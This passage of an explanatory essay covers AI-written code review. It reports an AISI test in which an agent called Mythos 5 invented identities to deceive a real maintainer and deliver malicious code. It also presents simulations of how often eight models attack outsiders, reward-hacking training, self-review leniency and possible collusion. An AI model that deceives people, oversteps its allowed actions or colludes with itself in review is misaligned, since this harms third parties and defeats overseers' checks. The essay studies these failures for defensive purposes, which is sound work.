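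Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarize Mythos 5's written reasoning. The Record reports that this summarizer at one point stopped and output a refusal to help with plans that involved manipulating people and taking over accounts. AISI took the refusal as support for the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal also suggests that the plan was readable in that reasoning, which a competent schemer would have tried to prevent.

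AISI says the unusual test conditions partly enabled the behavior. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, deliberately left internet access open, and not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders. In some runs, it had also given the agent the wrong instructions, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The wrong instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the right instructions behaved the same way in other runs.

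In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. The agent sometimes called them "personas" in its reasoning. If it believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise, "deception" would be a harsh word for what it did.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), a study for AISI, tested that excuse by replaying the incident in simulation. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued from there, with another model simulating the results of its actions.

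The model continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Adding a further section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would cause harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

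Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. The most common, appearing in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Another was that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise. But the model had found the project by searching for that theme, which, as the researchers put it, "screens off" the match as evidence. The model was also reasoning about origin, since it had to decide whether a person was real or staged, and it treated a result of its own search as evidence.

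The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they admit this is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had reached a similar preliminary view in August about this incident and three of Anthropic's own. It also identified a second failing, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow goal. To study where such conduct comes from, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that could reward cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems to succeed at its task, and it behaved worse than it had before that training.

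In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's follow-up, Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). That seems fair, even if the model had no aim of its own beyond the test. On the present evidence, this was deception in pursuit of an assigned task rather than scheming.

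The distinction hardly matters to the maintainer, because someone had planted a defect in code he was about to review and was adapting to his objections, just as a schemer would. It matters more to whoever runs the model. A schemer might plant a defect in any piece of work, whereas a model that deceives to finish a task will do it when the task gives it a reason, so the request is a better warning sign for that model than it is for a schemer. Here the request was a hacking challenge on a government computer, and the maintainer could not have known about it.

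### How much the exact model matters

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, repeating each challenge several times for most models. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it held back, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
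|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A maintainer would learn very little from knowing only that "Claude" wrote a contribution, because the rate falls from 60% to 0.3% between two versions of Mythos. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 stops mostly because of obstacles and may go further when there are fewer.

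The improvement in the newer Claude models may also be smaller than it appears, because they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is difficult to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

### When the origin is missing or false

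Suppose a project asks contributors to declare AI-written code and gives the declared code extra review. It receives 1,000 contributions, 400 of them written by AI. Honest contributors declare 390 of these, and one of the ten undeclared ones is malicious. The extra review covers the 390 declared contributions, none of which has a planted defect, while the malicious one is among the 610 that get no extra review. The declarations may still help with ordinary mistakes, but the rule draws reviewers' attention away from the contribution that most needs it.

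The maintainer would do better to treat a missing or unverifiable origin as evidence in itself. That evidence is weaker when more honest contributors also lack a verifiable history. Suppose 100,000 contributions include 10,000 from accounts with no verifiable history, and those accounts submit eight of the ten malicious contributions. A contribution from one of these accounts has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 45,000 for the rest.

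That is a 36-fold difference, yet 1,249 of every 1,250 unknown contributors have done nothing wrong. Refusing them all would hurt a project that depends on newcomers. Asking for a smaller change first, or running the code in isolation before reading the discussion about it, puts little burden on honest newcomers.

The advantage disappears if attackers can manufacture histories. If nine of the ten malicious contributions came from accounts with a record, both groups would have the same one in 10,000 risk. The XZ attacker spent more than two years earning trust by hand, but an AI agent can produce a record much faster. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called "Kai Gritun" that opened a GitHub account on February 1, 2026, and sent 103 pull requests to 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers accepted some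 of them, and the agent cited those successes in emails offering paid work. TechNadu does not report that any of the agent's code was malicious, but a list of accepted changes is no longer evidence that someone put in months of effort.

A false origin is much stronger evidence of bad intent than a missing one. Many honest people contribute under a pseudonym or use AI without mentioning it, but few invent a colleague to approve their work. If Demir had discovered that one author controlled both accounts, he would have had good reason to reject the change without reading it. He could not easily have discovered this, but AISI could, because it had the agents' logs. Whoever runs an agent usually has the most reliable record of its origin. AISI also worked with GitHub to notify the people the agents had contacted.

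### Disclosure rules and bans

The Linux kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants permits AI-written code, but the person who submits it must review it and take full responsibility for it. That person must also add the "Signed-off-by" line that every kernel patch needs, which certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. An AI agent may not add this line. The patch should also include an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model version.

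This rule would not have stopped the agent in July. It could have signed with its invented name and left out the second line, as the University of Minnesota researchers sent their bad patches from invented accounts. Being held responsible deters only people who can be found and who have a reputation or a job to lose.

The rule is more useful for code from honest contributors. If researchers discover next year that a particular model version writes weak cryptography, the kernel's developers can search the commit history for that version's name and review the patches that list it again. The maintainers who reviewed the Minnesota commits again had to find them by email address.

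In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, banned any contribution created with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. It did not cite sabotage, and a ban protects against sabotage no better than a disclosure rule does, because both rely on the contributor to obey. The July agent was already breaking rules. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that GitHub confirmed the agent's actions violated the site's terms of service.

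A ban does save time when agents can send a hundred patches in two weeks, because a maintainer who is confident that a model wrote a patch can reject it without having to find a fault in it. But the ban also turns away good patches and gives contributors who use AI anyway a reason to hide it. If they do, the project loses the record it would need to find their code later.

### Inferring authorship from the code

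If contributors won't say where code came from, it may be possible to tell from the code itself. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, collected 528 solutions to 31 security-related programming tasks. People had written 117 of them as answers on Stack Overflow, and nine openly available models had written the other 411. He reduced each solution to simple measurements, such as its length, comment density and number of outside libraries loaded, and trained a classifier on them.

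The classifier told human code from model code with 93% accuracy, compared with 78% for always guessing "model". It was 48% accurate at identifying which of seven models wrote a sample, compared with 17% for always guessing the most common one. It confused models from the same family more often than unrelated ones.

The way Rashidi gathered the code probably explains much of the 93%. He took the largest block of code from each human answer but asked the models for a complete solution. The most useful measurements were the sample's size, whether it contained functions, and the number of libraries. One would expect these to differ between an excerpt and a whole program, regardless of who wrote them. Several tasks had no human samples, and what the classifier learned in one programming language carried over unevenly to others. A typical patch offers much less to measure, because it changes a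 few lines in an existing file and has to match the style around it.

Even at 93% accuracy, the classifier would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Suppose a project receives 2,000 contributions that the contributors present as their own work, and models wrote 100 of them. If the classifier is wrong 7% of the time in each direction, it will flag 93 of those 100 and also 133 of the 1,900 that people wrote, so most of the accusations would be false. Nobody in Rashidi's study was trying to fool the classifier, but an agent that invents an engineer in Germany can also be expected to shorten its functions and drop its comments if that helps it avoid detection.

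Model authorship is also weak evidence of a planted defect, because developers now submit a great deal of honest code that models wrote. A mismatch between the code and its author's account of it is stronger evidence. If a contributor insists that she wrote every line by hand and the classifier rates the code as very likely model-written, the maintainer has a reason to ask her how the code works, and to run it in a sandbox while he waits for the answer.

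## What reviewers do when told who wrote the code

Knowing that a model wrote a patch is useful only if it changes how someone reviews the patch. People who want labels on AI-written code usually assume that the labels will improve review. Several experiments have tested parts of that assumption, mostly by showing people identical code under different labels.

A label naming the code's author can affect a review in three ways. The reviewer may put in more effort, by reading longer or running more tests. She may direct her effort better, by looking first where this kind of author tends to make mistakes. Or she may judge the same evidence differently, by rejecting a model's patch that she would have accepted from a colleague.

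The label helps the reviewer find defects only if it makes her search harder or look in better places. In the earlier invented example, she missed 20% of mistakes and wrongly rejected 10% of sound functions, so an accepted function had a 1.2% chance of containing a mistake. If the label improves her search enough to cut the miss rate to 15%, that chance falls to 0.9%. If the label only makes her more reluctant to accept code, she might reject a random tenth of the functions she would have accepted. Her miss rate would then fall to 18%, but she would also reject 19% of sound functions, and an accepted function would still have a 1.2% chance of containing a mistake.

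### Verdicts on identical code

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, had 37 computer science students review 60 short changes from real software projects while lying in a brain scanner with an eye tracker. Before each change, the students saw its supposed author, shown as a photograph of a man or a woman or as a computer avatar representing an automatic repair tool. Half of the students saw each change with one kind of author, and the other half saw it with a different kind.

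The students accepted 78.0% of the changes with the avatar, 79.7% of those with a man's photograph and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues describe the effect of the label as significant but small, and the women's photographs stood out more than the avatar did. Each label received roughly 570 reviews, so chance could easily explain the 1.7-point gap between the men's photographs and the avatar. The students spent an average of 21.7 seconds on both the men's and the machine's changes. The avatar therefore didn't make them read for longer, but the 25-second limit left them little time to do so. The brain scans don't show whether the students responded differently to the machine's code, because the researchers used them to compare responses to men's and women's code.

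In a larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and to accept or reject one proposed revision, a small edit offered in reply to a reviewer's comment. A label named a human or an AI as the revision's author, the code was simple or complex, and the revision was right or wrong. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often people accepted wrong revisions or rejected right ones, but people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

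This doesn't show that labels have no effect. If the participants divided evenly between the two labels and each judged one revision, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. It would probably have missed a four-point preference for human authors over the machine, like the one Huang's students showed. The result for complexity is easier to use, since an overseer can ask everyone for smaller and simpler changes without knowing who wrote them.

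### More time, but not a closer look

Being told who wrote a piece of code may change how reviewers examine it, even when their verdict stays the same. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, tracked the eye movements of ten students as they reviewed six patches to a program that draws charts. Each patch was randomly labeled with the name of a human programmer or a repair program. The students looked more at the patched code when the label named the human, and more at the tests when it named the repair program. Their acceptance rates, accuracy and review times did not differ significantly between the two labels, but with only 60 reviews, a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

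Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, ran a similar test with 32 professionals from 20 organizations. They took code written before October 2021 from two popular open-source projects, so that all of it was the work of people. They added some faults and labeled certain passages as the work of an invented AI tool, with a supposed date and prompt. Only some participants saw the label on any given passage.

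The participants looked at a passage for longer when it carried the label. The difference was negligible for very short or simple passages, about five seconds (33%) for a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. But their eyes jumped the same distance across the code with or without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, and conclude that the extra time did not make the review more thorough, although many participants had said they read the labelled code more thoroughly.

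The researchers did not count how many of the added faults people found, so the effect on the miss rate is unknown. The extra time may have helped, since an earlier eye-tracking study they cite found that people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more bugs. Jump length is only an indirect measure of care, because a reviewer who reads a passage twice at her usual pace does more checking without changing the length of her jumps.

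In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed theirs according to how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style and inconsistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. If reviewers are told only that code is "AI-generated", they have to guess what to look for, and at least some of them will guess wrong. Instructions on what to look for, like the security instructions in *Less is More*, may work better, and they needn't mention who wrote the code.

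The prompt was one of the more useful parts of the label. Fourteen participants used it, and some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the tool had produced what its user asked for. Unlike the word "AI", the prompt gives a reviewer something definite to compare with the code.

### When the label is true

Experiments with false or random labels isolate prejudice well, but they can't show how much a true label would help. A reviewer who responded to Khojah's label by searching for typical AI mistakes was wasting her time, because no AI had written the code. To find out whether knowing the origin helps people catch defects, researchers have to give them accurately labeled code whose origin is related to its defects.

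Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, came closest to doing this. They gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing code that GitHub's Copilot had written, with 12 bugs in all. Half of them knew Copilot had written the code. The other 14 were not told, and 11 of them never realized it.

The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs (97 of 168 attempts) and the uninformed group 44.6% (75 of 168). Each group had 14 people who attempted 12 bugs each, so informed participants fixed about one and a half more bugs on average. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort and looked at the screen for longer. They used search and navigation tools to trace the code about 4.6 times per task, compared with 2.8 in the uninformed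 group, though that difference could more easily be due to chance.

Better aim probably contributed, because Copilot's mistakes were often ones that few people would make. In one program, it had written the expected answers to the examples directly into the code. These numbers confused one participant, who thought they must have some special meaning. In another, Copilot had given a lion feathers. A reviewer who believes that a person wrote such a line may look for the reason behind it. Knowing that a model wrote it makes it easier to conclude that there isn't one. A game developer in Khojah's study said that he would assume a human had a reason for writing strangely complex code.

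Tang and colleagues also conclude that the informed group paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. Their evidence is the ratio of time spent on code to time spent on comments, which they report as 0.233 for the informed group and 0.179 for the other. As stated, these ratios would mean that both groups spent at least four times as long on the comments as on the code, and that the informed group spent a smaller share of its time on the comments. The researchers probably inverted the ratio, in which case their conclusion is right.

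The improvement in bug fixing is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about review because participants had to repair the bugs as well as find them. The informed group also seemed to use Copilot more, which may have helped with the repairs. All the code they checked contained bugs, so the experiment could not show whether the informed group would also have "fixed" more code that was sound. The bugs also came from an early version of Copilot. A reviewer who learned to look for those mistakes would be poorly prepared for the mistakes of a 2026 model, let alone for a defect that a model had planted where she was unlikely to look. None of these experiments included a defect of that kind.

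### What reviewers say they do

The label seems to matter much more when researchers ask developers about AI-written code than when they watch them review it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (October 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests from human authors and from AI. Initial trust in the AI's work was lower for 64.9% of respondents, the same for 24.3% and higher for 10.9%. In addition, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving it.

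| What reviewers say | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Their initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behavior are what most often satisfies them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves is what most often satisfies them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| They rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
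| If they can't settle a doubt in time, they approve and note it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If they can't settle a doubt in time, they block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |

If reviewers behaved as they say, the label would have all three effects. They would put in more effort by rewriting the logic. They would direct their effort better by reasoning through critical cases when a model may have written both the code and its tests. And they would reach a different verdict when they blocked a change over a doubt they would have noted but let pass in a colleague's code.

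But these are self-reports, and Rahman and colleagues say they didn't measure how authorship affects actual reviews. People asked the same question about human authors and then about AI may feel they should answer differently, even though they could always report no difference. Khojah's participants claimed a thoroughness that their eye movements did not show, and in a larger group the label had no clear effect on whether people accepted or rejected real code. The two results may not conflict, since the survey also concerned whole pull requests, for which a reviewer can demand tests or an explanation. Still, the 43.9% is better evidence of what developers think a careful reviewer should do than of how often they do it.

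The evidence respondents used to judge the source is also worrying. For human authors, 77.9% said that a track record influenced their trust, although the XZ attacker also had a track record. For AI authors, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who wrote the prompt, but only 32.3% considered the reputation of the AI tool. Yet AISI's simulated hacking challenges showed how much the exact model version can matter. Those tests were far from ordinary programming, but many reviewers may be ignoring which model wrote the code, one of the more informative facts about its origin.

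### Rejecting sound work

Stricter reviewers delay or reject good code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, changes that had passed the automated tests. They were less willing to accept AI-written changes for all eight types of change in the survey. For added tests, 81 respondents rated the AI's change lower than the human's and 39 rated it higher. For refactors, which reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 rated the AI's change lower and 21 rated it higher. The true effect of authorship is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human.

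Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often it stops a defective change. Suppose that 5% of the changes about which a reviewer has a lingering doubt are defective, and that she blocks 43.9% of all such changes instead of 19.4%. For every 100 doubtful changes, she then blocks about 24 more, of which roughly one is defective and 23 are sound. This is worthwhile only if letting a defect through does more than 19 times as much harm as holding up a sound change. An ordinary bug seldom does that much harm. A planted defect easily could, so she may be right to block a doubtful change from a model that might be scheming and to approve the same change from one that is merely careless.

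### When almost everything carries the label

An "AI-generated" label can direct extra effort to some changes only if others lack it. According to Borg (2025), Microsoft, Meta and Google had announced by mid-2025 that roughly a third of their new code was AI-generated, and the share has since risen sharply at the companies that build the models.

Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 1,000 changes, or six minutes each, and spends twice as long on a labelled change as on an unlabelled one. If 10% of the changes are labelled, each of those gets 10.9 minutes. If a third are labelled, each gets nine minutes. If 90% are labelled, each gets 6.3 minutes, hardly more than the six it would get without labels, and the extra time comes from the other 10%, which get only 3.2 minutes each. This assumes that reviewers keep spending twice as long on labelled changes, but they will probably start to tire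 of the label, as people do with any warning that appears on nearly everything.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) cautions that reviewers with long queues may respond differently to labels over time. A label alone doesn't verify anything, so Jarmak advises teams to measure how reviewers behave rather than how many changes are labeled. The experiments can't show how quickly the effect fades, because each participant reviewed code for a couple of hours at most. A missing label isn't very informative either, because, as *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) notes, developers have no clear norms for crediting AI and decide for themselves how open to be.

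More specific labels should stay useful for longer. When a model has written nearly every change, the label "AI-generated" no longer distinguishes one change from another, but the model version, the request and the outside text the model worked from still do.

### Judging the content first

Outside information can also change forensic scientists' verdicts. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) quotes the official finding that knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the verification. It also describes an experiment in which experts re-examined fingerprints they had judged before, this time with a story suggesting that the prints did not match. The story affected their judgment. *GenAI Mirage* (2023) lists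 similar findings, including that irrelevant DNA results biased fingerprint matching.

One remedy is *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features and how clear they are. She then sees the suspect's print, and after that any other information she needs. She may revise her opinion at each step, but the earlier record stays on file, so anyone can see what she changed and what she had just learned. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) describes a related division of labor, in which a case manager has all the case information and gives the examiner only what the analysis requires.

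An overseer could adapt this to code as follows.

1. Someone other than the reviewer removes the author's name, the account's history, any label and all comments from other people. The reviewer still gets the specification, because she can't judge the code without knowing what it is for.
2. She reviews the code and records what she found, which parts she checked, which she didn't, and whether she would accept it.
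3. She then learns the origin and looks again, this time wherever the origin suggests. She can change her verdict, but has to say whether she found something new.
4. The overseer makes the decision, using both records and the origin.

This would keep the overseer from counting the source twice. Suppose the odds that a change from an ordinary author contains a serious defect are 1 to 100, this source multiplies those odds by four, and something unusual in the code doubles them. The correct odds are then 8 to 100, or about 7%. If the reviewer's reported level of concern already allows for the source and the overseer allows for it again, the odds become 32 to 100, or about 24%.

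The first record also protects against reassurance. Some of Khojah's participants said they review code from senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly, which requires knowing whose code it is. Sinan Can Demir followed a similar procedure by luck in July, when he posted his warning before the invented engineer praised the code.

The experiments leave open whether telling reviewers the origin improves their search for defects or only makes them stricter. Over many changes, the two records would also help to answer this by showing whether reviewers who learn the origin often find new defects or mostly change their verdicts without finding any.

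### When the reviewer needs the origin first

Hiding the origin makes more sense in fingerprint examination than in code review. A fingerprint examiner decides whether two prints match, and a suspect's criminal record is irrelevant to that. A code reviewer looks for any kind of defect in more code than she can check completely, and knowing its origin can help her decide where to start.

Searching without that guide wastes time. Suppose a reviewer has one hour. A general review finds 20% of planted defects, as in the earlier example, and one focused on a particular model's known weaknesses finds 50%. If each finds half as many defects in half the time, splitting the hour between them finds about 32%. By spending half an hour without knowing the origin, she misses more than a third of the defects she could have found. The general review wastes less time when she is looking for ordinary mistakes,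 which may be anywhere.

The first stage would achieve almost nothing for some outputs, such as the points in Dual EC or a list of numbers from a biased teacher model. It would also hide any tendency to write worse code for certain customers, because the reviewer would need to know the requests to check for one. The reviewer may also need a warning for her own safety, since she shouldn't run a stranger's program on her own computer. A team that hides origins would have to run everything in isolation.

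In many of the remaining cases, a case manager can direct the reviewer's search without influencing her verdict. He knows the origin and gives her a list of things to check without saying why. If the model behind a patch has a history of weak cryptography, he asks her to examine the cryptography closely. He must sometimes make the same request for code from trusted colleagues, or she will soon be able to infer the origin from the request. These checks take time, but they also show how often trusted colleagues make the same mistakes, which the overseer needs to know before deciding that the model is worse.

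## When the reviewer and the author are the same model

In many teams the code reviewer is now an AI model, and often it is the same model that wrote the code. A developer asks an agent for a change, asks it to check the change before merging, and gets a reassuring answer. How often a reviewer misses problems depends on who wrote the code as well as who reviews it, so a model's record on other people's code may be a poor guide to how well it reviews its own.

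A model reviewing its own work may approve a defect for three reasons. It may have a *blind spot*, where whatever caused the defect also keeps the model from noticing it. It may be able to notice the defect but go easier on work it believes is its own. Or it may notice the defect and approve it on purpose, which is collusion and the only one of the three that requires a scheming model.

### Going easy on its own work

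Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured leniency by changing where a piece of work appeared in the conversation before a model rated it. In the neutral version, they pasted the work into the user's message in a new conversation. In the others, the work appeared as the model's own, either earlier in the same response or in its previous turn. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, on fixes for real software bugs, insecure code, and actions such as sending confidential documents to an outsider.

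One test used insecure patches that models had written after following malicious suggestions in a project's files. In one setting, the reviewing model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work as when it appeared in a new conversation. If the model approved 10% of the patches in a new conversation (an invented figure), it would approve 50% when asked right after writing them.

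The bug fixes allowed a more exact measurement, because software tests showed which ones worked. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, it gave a working fix a higher rating than a broken one in about 99% of comparisons. The figure fell to 89% when it rated each fix in the response that produced it, and to 92% when it did so in the next turn. Its ratings of broken fixes rose more than its ratings of working ones. An inability to recognize broken fixes can't explain the drop, since the same model told them from working ones almost perfectly in a new conversation.

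The question's format can't explain the bias either. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same two formats, presented as if Claude had written them, and still scored 99%. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had actually just produced, and often disappeared when another model had written the work. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own answers in some way, and compare the effect to people's tendency to defend a course of action they have chosen. Giving one of the models more room to reason made no consistent difference.

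This makes the bias easy to miss. A team might test a reviewing model on old patches by other authors, find that it is 99% accurate, and then have it check its own work at the end of each task, where it does much worse. The team needs to measure the miss rate on fresh work by the same model, in the format the team will use in practice.

The remedy is easy, since the team only has to paste the code into a new conversation, but it may not always help much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) put 150 errors into 30 programs, tutorials and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6 and asked models to list the faults. Moving the same model's review to a new conversation raised its F1 score from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But Song added the errors after Claude wrote the originals, so none of them came from an earlier choice that the model might defend.

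### Telling a model whose work it is

Simply telling a model "you wrote this" has a much smaller effect. When Khullar and colleagues changed only the stated author of an insecure patch, a model's average rating usually moved by less than half a point out of ten.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied such statements in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material with no writing style to recognize. They asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then had the same models score all the selections on a seven-point scale.

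Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 favored its own by 1.09 points, the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The average advantage for a judge's own work fell to 0.003 points.

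Next they labeled each selection as the judge's own or as another language model's, with half of the labels false. The "own" label added 0.43 points to the score, while the true source changed it by only 0.02. All ten judges scored "own" above "another model's", but the gap arose in different ways.

| Change from the judge's unlabeled scores | Judges |
|---|---|
| Raised "own" and lowered "another model's" | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
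| Raised "own" only | Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Lowered "another model's" only | GPT-5.5 |
| Lowered both, "another model's" more | Llama 4 Maverick |

An overseer who tells GPT-5.5 that a different model wrote something can therefore expect a harsher verdict, while Claude Opus 4.7 will hardly react. As with human reviewers, a harsher verdict doesn't mean a better search for defects. The label's effect also varies by criterion. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

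Stated authorship has a small effect in both studies, though they seem to disagree about whether it matters. The shift is 0.43 points on a seven-point scale in one, about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from zero to ten in the other, or 5%. Asking a model to judge what it has just written can have a large effect.

### How much a model can find in its own code

A new conversation doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked when it wrote the code. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested how often that is a problem. Five models wrote code for security-sensitive tasks, and an automated solver proved that some of the programs were vulnerable by finding an input that would trigger the fault. Blain and Noiseux then asked the models to review the security of 89 of these programs, with each model reviewing its own. The models recognized 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o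 did worst, recognizing 12 of 18, and Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its own.

Models can therefore detect many of the mistakes they make. Asking the same five models in advance to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. They were much better at catching vulnerabilities in review than at avoiding them while writing, which is a good reason to ask for a self-review even though the reviewer isn't independent.

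The test probably overstates the models' ability, because every program in it was vulnerable. A model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%, and Mistral Large may have come close to calling everything insecure. If the models would also have flagged 70% of sound programs, a pass from one of them would lower the odds of a vulnerability by less than a third. Many of the 89 faults also followed one well-known pattern, in which a program fails to check the size of a memory request. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool that found the faults. Their stake in the tool matters more for their claim that six rival tools missed 88 of 90 proven faults than for the self-review.

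### Different models, similar mistakes

A different model may still miss the author's errors when it reviews the work, because different models share many blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, even when those came from different developers.

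A judge that shares an error with the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large Qwen model scored the answers of a small Qwen model as 71% correct and those of a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A shared false belief is enough to produce this bias, even if the judge doesn't recognize whose work it is grading.

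Code has the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defense program. In the new experiment, AI agents wrote 48 versions using various models and three programming languages, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent.

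Most of the faulty versions went wrong in the same place. The specification asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, thin triangle, that circle can be far too large. A reviewing model that reads the specification the same way will find nothing wrong with the code. The human programmers of 1986 also tended to fail together, largely on the geometry, so shared mistakes are not unique to AI.

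Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and let groups of five programs vote on each answer. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model.

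### When two reviewers miss the same defect

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often the two miss the same things. Suppose each misses a share m of defects, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same defects. Then

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the second catches 80% of what the first missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12), and the second catches only 40% of what the first missed.

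In the earlier example, a second independent review cut the chance of a mistake in an accepted function from 1.2% to about 0.26%. With a correlation of 0.5, a second review would cut it only to about 0.8%, so an overseer who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of a mistake by a factor of about three.

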